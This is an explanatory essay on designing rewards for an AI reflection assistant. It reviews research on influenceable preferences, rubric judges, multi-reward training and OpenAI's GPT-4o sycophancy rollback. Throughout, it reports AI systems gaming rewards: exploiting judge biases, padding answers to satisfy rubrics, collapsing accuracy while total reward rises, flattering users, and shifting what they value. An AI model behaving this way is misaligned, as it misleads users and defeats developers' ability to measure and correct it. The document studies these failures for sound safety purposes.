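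After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but any company that tries this will have difficulty using long-term outcomes as a reward. *GenRec* (2026) reports that Netflix's engineers consider true long-term measures too noisy and slow, so they train their recommendation model with rewards that estimate, from past data, how strongly a viewer's immediate behavior is connected with long-term outcomes. A company with a reflection assistant could likewise train a model to predict from a transcript how much regret the user will feel three months later, and use the prediction as a reward. That prediction would be another proxy, so the company would need to keep collecting real follow-ups to notice when the predictions became inaccurate.

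### Endorsement that the assistant produced

Even if all these problems were solved and Ruth sincerely said a year later that the conversation was good for her, the assistant might have shaped the standards she used to judge it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants to eat better and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. She ends up truly satisfied, but at the time she made the request she would have been horrified by this outcome.

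To analyze such cases, Carroll and colleagues write θ for everything about a person that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. θ can change over time, and the AI system can change it. A developer who adds up rewards over a period then has to decide whose evaluation to use. These are three of the eight objectives that they compare, where R is the reward at step t and H is the end of the period:

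| Whose evaluation counts | Quantity to maximize | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user at the start | Σ R(t; θ₀) | The assistant holds her to views she would have outgrown |
| The user at each moment | Σ R(t; θₜ) | The assistant changes her so that later moments score higher |
| The user at the end | Σ R(t; θ_H) | Objections she had along the way count for nothing |

A follow-up survey used as a reward comes close to the last row. It is appealing because people often judge better in retrospect. But Carroll and colleagues warn that it lets an AI system influence the user in any way, as long as she approves afterwards. In another of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would make him a believer who rates every further exposure at +100. Converting him gives the system a net gain from the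 third step on if his evaluation at each moment counts, and after one step if only his final evaluation counts.

Waiting longer to measure can therefore help or hurt. Carroll and colleagues also describe clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes over a longer period has less incentive to use it. In Bob's case, a longer period has the opposite effect, because it gives the system more time to benefit from having changed him. A three-month follow-up would discourage Ruth's assistant from making false claims about her pension, because she would discover them, but it could reward the assistant for changing what she cares about. That danger is greater if she talks to the assistant every week than if she uses it once.

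Experiments suggest that regular use of AI can change what people want or enjoy. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and asked them at the start and end whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. It reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found this effect in a three-week experiment. If Ruth came to find her brother tiring compared with the assistant, she might well rate the assistant highly for that reason.

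Going by Ruth's original views instead would penalize good changes of mind as well as bad ones. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals permits only behavior that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI system at all. Telling Ruth about unpaid leave would probably pass this test, whether she judged it before the conversation, after resigning or while on leave. Talking her out of her dread of being poor at 75 would fail, because the Ruth who feels that dread would object, even if she were serene afterwards. When the possible versions of a person disagree strongly, the only behavior it permits may be to do nothing.

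A company can test whether its assistant changes what people care about, even though it can't interview every person Ruth might have become. It could reuse the comparison with a balanced leaflet, asking both groups what matters to them before they start and again after a year. If the assistant's users then cared much less about money than the leaflet's readers did, their approval would be weaker evidence that the assistant had served them well. The survey couldn't show whether the change was for the better, so someone would also have to read the conversations to see whether the assistant had given people reasons they could examine or had just soothed them until they stopped worrying.

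## Rewarding an assistant for surfacing tradeoffs

A developer can find out whether the assistant gave Ruth anything to think about by checking whether it surfaced a tradeoff during the conversation, instead of waiting a year. Surfacing a tradeoff means making explicit a conflict between things she values. Suppose Ruth mentions her promise to her mother and, half an hour later, her dread of being poor at 75, without connecting them. If the assistant connects them, she can consider how much financial security she would give up to keep the promise. Her clarity rating may well fall when this happens, so the developer would have to reward surfacing tradeoffs separately.

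A precise version of the reward credits the assistant for surfacing a conflict between two values only if four conditions hold. Both values must be the user's own. Among her real options, getting more of one must mean getting less of the other. She must not have already stated the conflict. And she must engage with it, for instance by saying what she would give up, correcting the assistant's account of her values, or reconsidering an option. She doesn't have to change her mind. If Ruth replies that she would live on toast to keep her promise, she has engaged with the conflict and settled it.

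### Scoring two replies

In an invented example, the assistant could answer Ruth in two ways. It could say, "You've thought about this carefully. Whatever you choose will come from love, and you'll be fine." Ruth thanks it. Or it could say, "You want to keep your promise to your mother, but you've also said you dread being poor at 75. If you resign, your pension stops growing. How much of that financial security would you give up to look after him yourself?" Ruth answers that she promised he would be looked after, and that keeping this promise doesn't require her to go broke.

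| Criterion | Weight | Reassuring reply | Reply naming a tradeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two things that Ruth has said she values | 1 | No | Yes |
| Her real options set these two against each other | 2 | No | Yes |
| Ruth had not already pointed out the conflict | 1 | No | Yes |
| Ruth takes up the conflict in her next message | 3 | No | Yes |
| Decides for Ruth which value matters more | −3 | No | No |
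| **Score** | | **0.3** | **1.0** |

The score follows a formula that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*:

score = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

The reassuring reply gets (0 + 3) / 10 = 0.3 only because it doesn't make Ruth's decision for her. The other reply gets (7 + 3) / 10 = 1.

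A weighted sum is more lenient than the definition because it gives partial credit. If Ruth had opened the conversation with this conflict, a reply that repeated it to her could still score 0.9. The developer could instead give credit only when all four desirable criteria hold. But then almost every reply would get the same score early in training, and the usual methods learn only from differences between scores.

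### How a judge model applies the rubric

The judge, a second language model, reads the conversation, the criteria and each of the assistant's drafts, and answers yes or no to each criterion. A program turns the answers into a score for each draft and compares it with the average for all the drafts of that reply. If four drafts score 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, the average is 0.575, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. The 0.3 for avoiding a fault therefore gives the reassuring draft no advantage over other drafts that avoid it too.

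Uptake complicates this because Ruth answers only the draft she sees. To score the other drafts, the developer needs either a simulated user to answer them or a reward model that predicts how real users would respond.

Developers already use rubric-based rewards for medical advice and other tasks where no program can check the answer. They can read the criteria and argue about them, which they can't do with a reward model that outputs a single number. But a rubric score is still a proxy, and several experiments from 2026 show how models learn to raise it without giving better answers.

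### Fooling the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. They had a panel of three leading models check the judges' decisions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and measured what share all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

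Both judges wrongly gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, implied something it was supposed to state, or touched on the right topic without making the required point. A judge might make all three mistakes by accepting "Caring for a parent can have financial implications" as a statement of the conflict between Ruth's promise and her fear of poverty. Splitting the definition into separate yes-or-no criteria should make partial matches easier to catch.

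A judge can also favor features that the rubric doesn't mention. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created such biases by adding a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise of the reply itself. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus. It started doing so between training steps 68 and 478, generally sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

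That pattern matters for a tradeoff reward because phrases like "on the other hand" and "there's a tension here" often accompany a real tradeoff. If the judge rewards the phrases themselves, the assistant would probably learn to use them early in training.

### Satisfying the rubric with worse answers

A better judge doesn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

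The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% depended on being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or misleading. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the researchers trained each version only once. But the sample rubric for Ruth has the same weakness, with 70% of its weight on things that should be present and none on keeping the reply short.

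Changing the rubric during training helps somewhat. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out a third to a half of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick was rewarded every time. Without this, a model trained on science questions eventually filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and a stronger judge's score for them fell 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out about half the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. Leaving out criteria with similar meanings together worked better still, since otherwise a near-duplicate kept rewarding the same trick. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another method, which repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

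### How well assistants support people's judgment now

A developer needs to know how often an assistant already leaves people in charge of their decisions before rewarding it for doing so. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on six dimensions of support for human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future.

| Dimension | What the simulated user does | Average score |
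|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Holds an unusual value that conflicts with a conventional benefit | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Wants the assistant to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
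| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

For each dimension, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 test messages and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters of similar messages, and took the most typical message from each. Another model, o3, scored the replies by starting at ten and subtracting points for listed faults. In the learning tests, for instance, it subtracted seven points if a reply gave the final answer.

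The tests most relevant to Ruth are those in which users asked the assistant to make a life decision and gave reasons why it should, such as stress. The assistant typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7% on these tests and OpenAI's 21.2%. But Anthropic's models did worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 23.3%. In those tests, a user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money, and the assistant lost points for steering them towards money. A model can therefore be good at leaving decisions to people and still push them towards conventional values.

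These scores depend on debatable judgments about what supports agency. When 468 people scored some of the same replies, o3's scores agreed moderately with their average, and better than individual people's did (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, far above any other model, but almost any addition to the message lowered its score, even a request to act as a helpful assistant.

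Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, report newer scores on related tests. They turned the benchmark's criteria into 40 yes-or-no checks and applied them to ten 2026 models in conversations of up to six turns. The models showed the desirable behaviors in 72.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 45.8%. These scores don't show that models have improved since 2025, because the scoring is different and the simulated users now push back.

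A more relevant set of checks in the same study tests whether a model gives people the context, tradeoffs and resources to judge for themselves instead of telling them what to do. Models showed the desirable behaviors in only 47.1% of these conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 25.6%. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so models may do better in ordinary conversations.

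In one conversation, a user was choosing between a stable but stagnant job and an offer in another city, with better career prospects but higher housing costs and less time with family. GPT-5.6 Terra began with a way to compare the two and questions about what the user could afford. When the frustrated user demanded a definite answer, the model answered, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged this, it admitted that it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing tradeoffs. Scoring only the last reply would have missed the overconfident advice.

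### When to disagree and when to hold back

Recommending something may not be a failure. Under Forethought's draft instructions for AI advisers, which their author calls very tentative, the assistant should give a recommendation if the user asks for one and it has enough context. In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, the assistant has only a single message, so asking questions first would satisfy both their standard and Forethought's. After forty minutes with Ruth, it has much more context. The problem with "Turn down this offer" is that the assistant made a conditional judgment unconditional because Ruth was frustrated, not because it had learned anything new.

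If Ruth asked the assistant what it would do, it could say that it would try unpaid leave first because she could still resign later, and that this assumes her security matters to her about as much as being with her father. She could then reject the assumption. The sample rubric should not penalize this reply, because it recommends an option but still lets her weigh her own values.

Forethought's draft also describes how to raise something the user hasn't asked about. The assistant should say that it is raising a separate point rather than pretend that the point answers the question. It can mention a bias that may be affecting the user, but as something anyone in her position might face. If a decision is unusually consequential, the assistant can ask whether she should be making it quickly, alone or with the information she has. After explaining why it disagrees, the assistant should move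 on and help with the user's plan if she asks, unless the plan is harmful.

An assistant should just answer a clear question if it has enough context. It needs a stronger reason to raise a new consideration when the stakes are low or the user is unlikely to welcome it. Forethought suggests asking, "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?"

The words "or in hindsight" are important because, under another line of the draft, the assistant should not reframe a question if it expects the user to find this frustrating. An assistant trained on approval signals could learn to expect frustration whenever it had something unwelcome to say. For a decision like Ruth's, a developer would do better to let expected annoyance affect how and how often the assistant raises a serious conflict, but not whether it does so.

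### Rewarding the discovery of what someone wants

Ruth may not know her values precisely enough to say where the conflict lies. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built DiscoverLLM, a method for training assistants to help people who can't yet say what they want. They represent a simulated user's intents as a tree that runs from vague to specific. For a user who wants a poem, one branch might run from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". At first, the user knows only the top of the tree and can't ask for anything further down.

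A reply uncovers the next intent if it asks about that intent directly or shows an example that fits it. Near misses also count a little, since seeing a poem about a wolf may help someone realize that they want a tamer animal. The reward for each reply is

reward = number of newly discovered intents − length penalty

The length penalty is at most 1. A reply that uncovers two intents but runs slightly long, with a penalty of 0.4, earns a reward of 1.6.

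In simulated creative-writing tasks, the best trained version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.2 out of 100 for discovering users' intents. The original model scored 35.2, or 39.0 when instructed to help users work out what they wanted. Models that mostly asked clarifying questions did poorly because the simulated users couldn't answer. The best model had learned to alternate between offering several options and developing one. This suggests that if Ruth can't say how much security she needs, the assistant might do better to describe an ordinary week on leave and one after resigning, then ask which parts bother her.

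Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Of those using the trained model, 84% rated their satisfaction with the interaction at least 7 out of 10, compared with 78% for the original model and 72% for the original model with instructions. With about 25 people per group, the gap between 84% and 78% amounts to one or two people. Some said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options "overwhelming". These results measure how much people liked the assistant's help with writing, so they are weak evidence about whether such an assistant would help someone weigh a promise.

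### Whether the values were there already

DiscoverLLM assumes that users have latent intents, which they would recognize if someone pointed them out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have no direction at first and form their intents during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over them. Their simulated users can't be led astray like this because they accept only intents already in the tree. They also never abandon an intent once they discover it.

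Parts of Ruth's case fit this model. She may have cared about her independence for years without putting it into words, and recognize it when the assistant describes sharing a kitchen with her father. But when she decides that her promise never required her to resign, she is revising a value, and the model leaves out such revisions. She may also have no settled view about how much a daughter owes her father. If the assistant suggests one and she says "yes, that's it", the reward would be the same whether she had discovered a conviction or just acquired one.

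The trees also contain no tradeoffs. Kim and colleagues construct each tree from a finished piece of work, such as a story, by listing the requirements it meets and making them gradually vaguer. A user's intents are therefore always compatible, since the original work satisfies them all. Ruth, by contrast, may have no option that satisfies everything she wants. To train a reflection assistant this way, a developer would need simulated users whose values conflict, who can drop or reinterpret a value, and who sometimes accept suggestions that don't suit them. Otherwise, training would never expose the assistant to the harm of leading users to adopt ideas that don't suit them.

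A company could test for this effect by randomly giving similar research volunteers opposite suggestions. It would tell some that they seem to want to be needed, and others that they seem to want their independence. If both groups agreed equally readily, their agreement would be poor evidence that they had held those values before the suggestion.

### What scoring uptake can fix

The simplest way to game a tradeoff reward is to add a generic caveat, such as "Of course, there are pros and cons to every choice." A careless judge may give credit for it, much as rubrics for medical answers can reward boilerplate disclaimers. Scoring whether Ruth takes up the tradeoff in her reply, instead of scoring the assistant's text, mostly solves this problem, because people rarely have anything to say about such a caveat.

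Overload is harder to prevent. Suppose the assistant lists twelve conflicts, and Ruth has a 10% chance of taking up each. On average she would take up 1.2, twice as many as if the assistant raised one well-chosen conflict with a 60% chance. Rewarding only uptake would therefore favor the list, even though it would exhaust her. If the assistant earned one point for each conflict she took up and lost 0.1 points for each one it raised, the list would earn an average of 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 points and the single conflict 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

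False balance means presenting two considerations as evenly matched when they aren't. The assistant might set Ruth's fondness for her colleagues against her fear of poverty as if they mattered equally to her. Measuring uptake helps here if it includes replies like "I'd miss them, but that's not what's keeping me awake." If the judge counts only agreement, the assistant will learn to look for conflicts that users accept, whether or not they matter much. The assistant should also be able to earn full marks when no serious conflict remains. For example, if Ruth's employer offers her paid leave and her father is delighted, it would be tiresome for the assistant to keep looking for a downside.

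Scoring uptake does little to stop the assistant from inventing dilemmas. If it tells Ruth that she must choose between her father and her job, she may agonize over the decision, even though unpaid leave would let her put off that choice. Her distress would look like excellent uptake. The judge therefore needs the same facts as the answer key for a knowledge check, including the leave policy, and should give no credit for a conflict that one of her real options would remove.

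The most serious failure is that the assistant chooses which values count. Every conflict it raises may be real, relevant and new to Ruth, but if it keeps returning to her father's loneliness and never mentions that she likes her job, it still steers her. Rewarding uptake could make this worse by favoring whichever values get the strongest response, and guilt about a parent will usually get a stronger one than contentment at work. The wording of the rubric can also bias the assistant, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics for values like supportiveness made models slightly more sycophantic.

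A developer could look for such steering by changing one detail of a conversation and checking whether the assistant raises different conflicts. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did something similar with age by writing matched scenarios for teenagers and adults. When the user was a teenager, models were 6.7 percentage points less likely to acknowledge legitimate tradeoffs or ask about the user's circumstances, on the checks about giving people information to judge for themselves. A developer could replace Ruth with a son who has the same job, promise and pension. If the assistant then talked more about money and less about duty, it would be applying its own view of what should matter to sons and daughters.

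Rewarding uptake also gives the assistant a reason to manufacture it. It could end every reply with "Does that resonate?", which invites a polite yes, or state the conflict so neatly that Ruth only has to repeat it. The judge could guard against this by reading her messages without seeing the assistant's, as Macina and colleagues did when testing their simulated students, and by giving credit only if she adds something of her own. Her remark that she never promised to go broke would pass, because the assistant's question didn't supply it. But some people type very little even when they are thinking hard. If Ruth closes the laptop without answering and lies awake thinking about the question, the conversation will score as a failure under this reward.

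## Combining the measures in training and in release decisions

Knowledge checks, delayed measures and tradeoff scores each miss something, so a company would probably use several of them alongside its users' ratings. It would have to decide how much weight to give each. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong partly because of how OpenAI combined its measures.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they intended. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

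The new reward for thumbs ratings was one of several changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A reward can therefore be informative and still do harm by diluting a more important one. The rewards may not have been the only cause, since Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed a system message with unintended effects.

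The company also combined its release tests badly, letting good results outweigh its expert testers' doubts. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, considers this the biggest mistake. The model had done well in the A/B test and on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. But no release test measured sycophancy, and some of the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

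### What OpenAI did next

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to change its release process so that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some models early.

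According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI graded responses for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for its successor. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

That is a large improvement, but sycophancy scores are now a training target too. If the graders used in training and testing detect the same kinds of flattery, a model could score well on both by flattering people in ways that neither detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this as a long-term worry but accepts that subtler sycophancy is better than the blatant kind for now. Naveed and Fain's benchmark, which presents each quarrel from both sides, would be one independent test.

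OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which it describes in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before the company's staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these tests because of the model's hacking ability, not its effect on people's decisions, but the same kind of rule could apply to a reflection assistant.

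### A sum, a floor and a veto

Suppose a company has two finished candidates for Ruth's assistant, one that mostly examines users' options and one that mostly reassures them. For each, the company has average scores from 0 to 100 for clarity ratings, a knowledge check and surfaced tradeoffs. In an audit, reviewers also asked some users about the most important question their conversation had left out and counted how many then changed their plans.

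| Measure or rule (invented figures) | Examining assistant | Reassuring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity rating | 60 | 90 |
| Knowledge check | 75 | 60 |
| Surfaced tradeoffs | 70 | 55 |
| Users who changed plans in the audit | 14% | 22% |
| **Weighted sum** (weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25) | 66 | **74, wins** |
| **Constraint** (knowledge at least 65, tradeoffs at least 60) | **Wins** | Below both floors |
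| **Veto** (no more than 10% change plans) | Blocked | Blocked |

In the weighted sum, clarity has twice the weight of knowledge, so one extra point of clarity makes up for two lost points of knowledge. The assistants would tie if the weights were equal, and the examining assistant would win if clarity had less weight than knowledge. The scores don't show which weights are right.

Under the constraint, the company picks the candidate with the highest clarity rating among those that clear both floors, so a knowledge score below 65 rules a candidate out however high its clarity rating. The veto blocks both candidates regardless of their three scores, because too many users missed something that mattered. The company keeps its current version and has to find out what the examining assistant leaves out.

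A company can use sums and constraints during training as well as at release. A veto comes only after training, so it can stop a bad assistant from reaching users but doesn't produce a better one.

### What goes wrong when rewards are added up

A weighted sum can fail even if every reward in it measures something worthwhile. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. A short, neatly formatted wrong answer earned two of the three rewards and was much easier to produce than a correct one.

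Training with equal weights lowered one model's average accuracy on three tests from 56% to 38%. The researchers' method, which shifts weight towards whichever reward is lagging, unstable or no longer improving, raised it to 61%. But the average of the three scores was 75 for the model trained with equal weights and only 67 for the more accurate one, so a company that chose by that average would have released the less accurate model. Equal weights don't always reduce accuracy, since a second model became more accurate with them.

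In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why training tends to favor the easier of two rewards. Their argument also applies to a reflection assistant that earns one point if a reply makes the user feel clearer and one point if it teaches her something. Suppose a reassuring reply always earns the clarity point and earns the knowledge point 10% of the time, while an examining reply earns the clarity point 10% of the time and the knowledge point 91% of the time. On average, the reassuring reply earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.10 points and the examining reply earns 0.1 + 0.91 = 1.01. Training therefore favors reassurance, even though teaching the user something matters more and the examining reply almost always does it. Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that this happens even if the assistant gives mostly examining replies at the start.

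Their remedy is a gate, which credits the secondary reward only when a response has also earned the primary one. If each kind of reply earns both points 10% of the time, the reassuring reply now averages 0.2 points and the examining reply still averages 1.01. In an experiment with rewards for correctness and brevity, a model trained with the gate solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% for a model trained on the sum of the two rewards. Its answers were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Reducing the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

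To decide which reward comes first, Li and colleagues train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that changes the model least. In their tests, this was always correctness. The method could fail for a reflection assistant, because teaching it to end every conversation with one stock reassurance might change it less than teaching it to examine people's options. The developer should instead put knowledge first. Ruth's rating of 4 would then count only if she had also learned something.

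### How a floor works during training

With a floor, the developer asks for the highest clarity rating that training can reach while average knowledge stays above a set level. The usual method turns this into a reward whose weights change as training goes on:

reward = clarity + λ × (knowledge − floor)

The multiplier λ is never negative. It rises while average knowledge is below the floor and falls while it is above. *IR³* (2026) compares this to a thermostat. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the assistant tries a reply that raises clarity by 4 points but lowers knowledge by 5. The reply scores 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5, so training reinforces it. If average knowledge then drops below the floor and λ climbs to 1, the same reply scores 4 − 1 × 5 = −1, and training discourages it. With several floors and several ordinary goals, a developer can give each floor its own multiplier and each goal a fixed weight, as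 in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this method to make a chatbot more helpful while limiting harm. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to a set of difficult prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and people also found the chatbot more helpful. The researchers compared the first round with seven fixed weightings. Very high or very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate weights did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

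They also asked their annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, but on only 62% of single overall preferences. A company could likewise ask Ruth separately how clear she is on what matters to her and how well she understands her options.

The floor in this method applies to an average. If nine users in ten score 70 on the knowledge check and the tenth scores 20, the average is 65, and the assistant meets the floor despite teaching some people almost nothing. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be safe, but they constrained the average instead because the stricter condition was too hard to guarantee. Even the average may miss the limit, since their method doesn't formally guarantee that the finished model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety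 Constraints* (2025) points this out and proposes an alternative with a probabilistic guarantee. Constraints also failed to protect accuracy in some of Li and colleagues' experiments. A gate is stricter because it checks each conversation separately.

A developer could also cap the clarity rating. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, GPT-2, to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards for how closely its replies resembled real ones. Quality improved as each reward rose to a certain level, then declined. Training that held both rewards at those levels gave the best results and remained stable when run for three times as long. Setting the levels 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

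For Ruth's assistant, this would mean raising the average clarity rating to perhaps 4.1 and no further. But clarity ratings alone aren't enough to set that limit. Moskovitz and colleagues found their limits using a separate measure of quality, an average of several other text scores.

### What no reward covers

Adding a reward for each quality that goes missing can create new failures. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (a 2026 survey) warns that every added component also gives the model something new to exploit. A long list of rewards can also omit the main goal. In *LIFT* (2026), researchers trained a model with a checker that gave full marks when a response met every formal constraint in the prompt, such as nesting quotation marks three levels deep, but did not test whether the response answered the question. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18, and many of the shortest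 answers were gibberish that scored highly.

Image generators show the same pattern in a milder form. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on a single score produced pictures with simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. Adding more rewards delayed and reduced the damage, but shortcuts could still dominate if training went on long enough.

Suppose Ruth's company rewards clarity, knowledge and surfaced tradeoffs. Before training, the assistant might have suggested that she stop typing and ring her father. That suggestion doesn't answer a test question or name a conflict, and she may not feel any clearer until she has spoken to him. Training would replace it with something that scores better, just as the contractor in the multitask model neglects unmeasured work. Adding measures still helps if what they cover is more important than what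 they displace. But all three measures are taken on the same evening from the same conversation, so they may well all miss what happens afterwards.

### Measures that training never touches

For that reason, the company needs at least one held-out measure that it uses only to check the assistant. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgments for this. Held-out evidence is also the only sound basis for deciding when to stop training because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes, waiting for the training score to level off can mean stopping too late.

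Ruth's company might train on a pool of test questions and a tradeoff rubric, but hold out teach-back and the three-month follow-up. It should also check that the held-out measures differ enough from the training ones to show whether the assistant has learned a trick that raises its training scores without helping users. OpenAI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. Half of the test prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

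A held-out measure becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a bad version of the assistant has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck. If the company submits ten bad versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. If one does, the company has selected it for luck, even though it never trained on the measure. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, recruiting new users for each audit, and keeping another measure that it doesn't use in release decisions.

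Random audits of ordinary conversations can find problems that nobody thought to test for. If an assistant exploits 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one with an exploited user. But reviewers could easily dismiss a single odd conversation, so when they find one they should read more conversations with similar users. The sampling should also stay random, because a model may learn to evade a fixed rule, as Wang and colleagues' results hinted.

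The company should stop using a measure in training when it stops correlating with the others. For example, before training, users who scored 80 on the knowledge check might also have explained their options well to someone else. If users of the new version score 80 but explain their options poorly, the assistant has probably learned to coach users for the check. Removing the reward won't undo this, so the company would need to go back to an earlier version and train it with new questions. A measure can also stop being useful because every model does well on it, which is why OpenAI dropped two of its older tests for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material.

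### Whether to reward clarity at all

The best argument for keeping clarity ratings in training, despite the many ways this can go wrong, is that Ruth has authority over her own preferences. Experts write the knowledge questions and the tradeoff rubric, so she can object only through her own rating. The experts may care more about pensions than about promises, and a company that trains only on their measures could produce an assistant that lectures her on retirement income and scores well for doing so.

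Indecision also does harm. If Ruth lies awake for three months, undecided, she suffers and her father goes without help. An assistant that taught her one more fact about her pension but prolonged her worry by a month might be doing her a disservice. Neither the knowledge check nor the tradeoff score would reflect this, but a clarity rating probably would.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to look beyond immediate approval, but they also take the danger of paternalism seriously. They note that letting people opt in doesn't remove this danger, because defaults and labels can still steer people.

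People who would use the rating only as a diagnostic can accept all of this, including that Ruth should decide what matters to her, and still object to training an assistant on how decided she feels. Training selects for whatever raises the rating, including a one-sided selection of facts that she can't detect, and this undermines the authority over her own decision that the rating was supposed to protect.

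Staff could use the rating as a diagnostic, to choose which conversations to read. Low ratings are probably more useful than high ones, as OpenAI suggests of the thumbs-down. If Ruth presses 2, a reviewer can find out whether the assistant confused her or told her something true and unwelcome. Only the confusion needs fixing, but a reward model would give both a low score. The rating becomes a target again, however, as soon as managers use it to choose between versions or judge a team.

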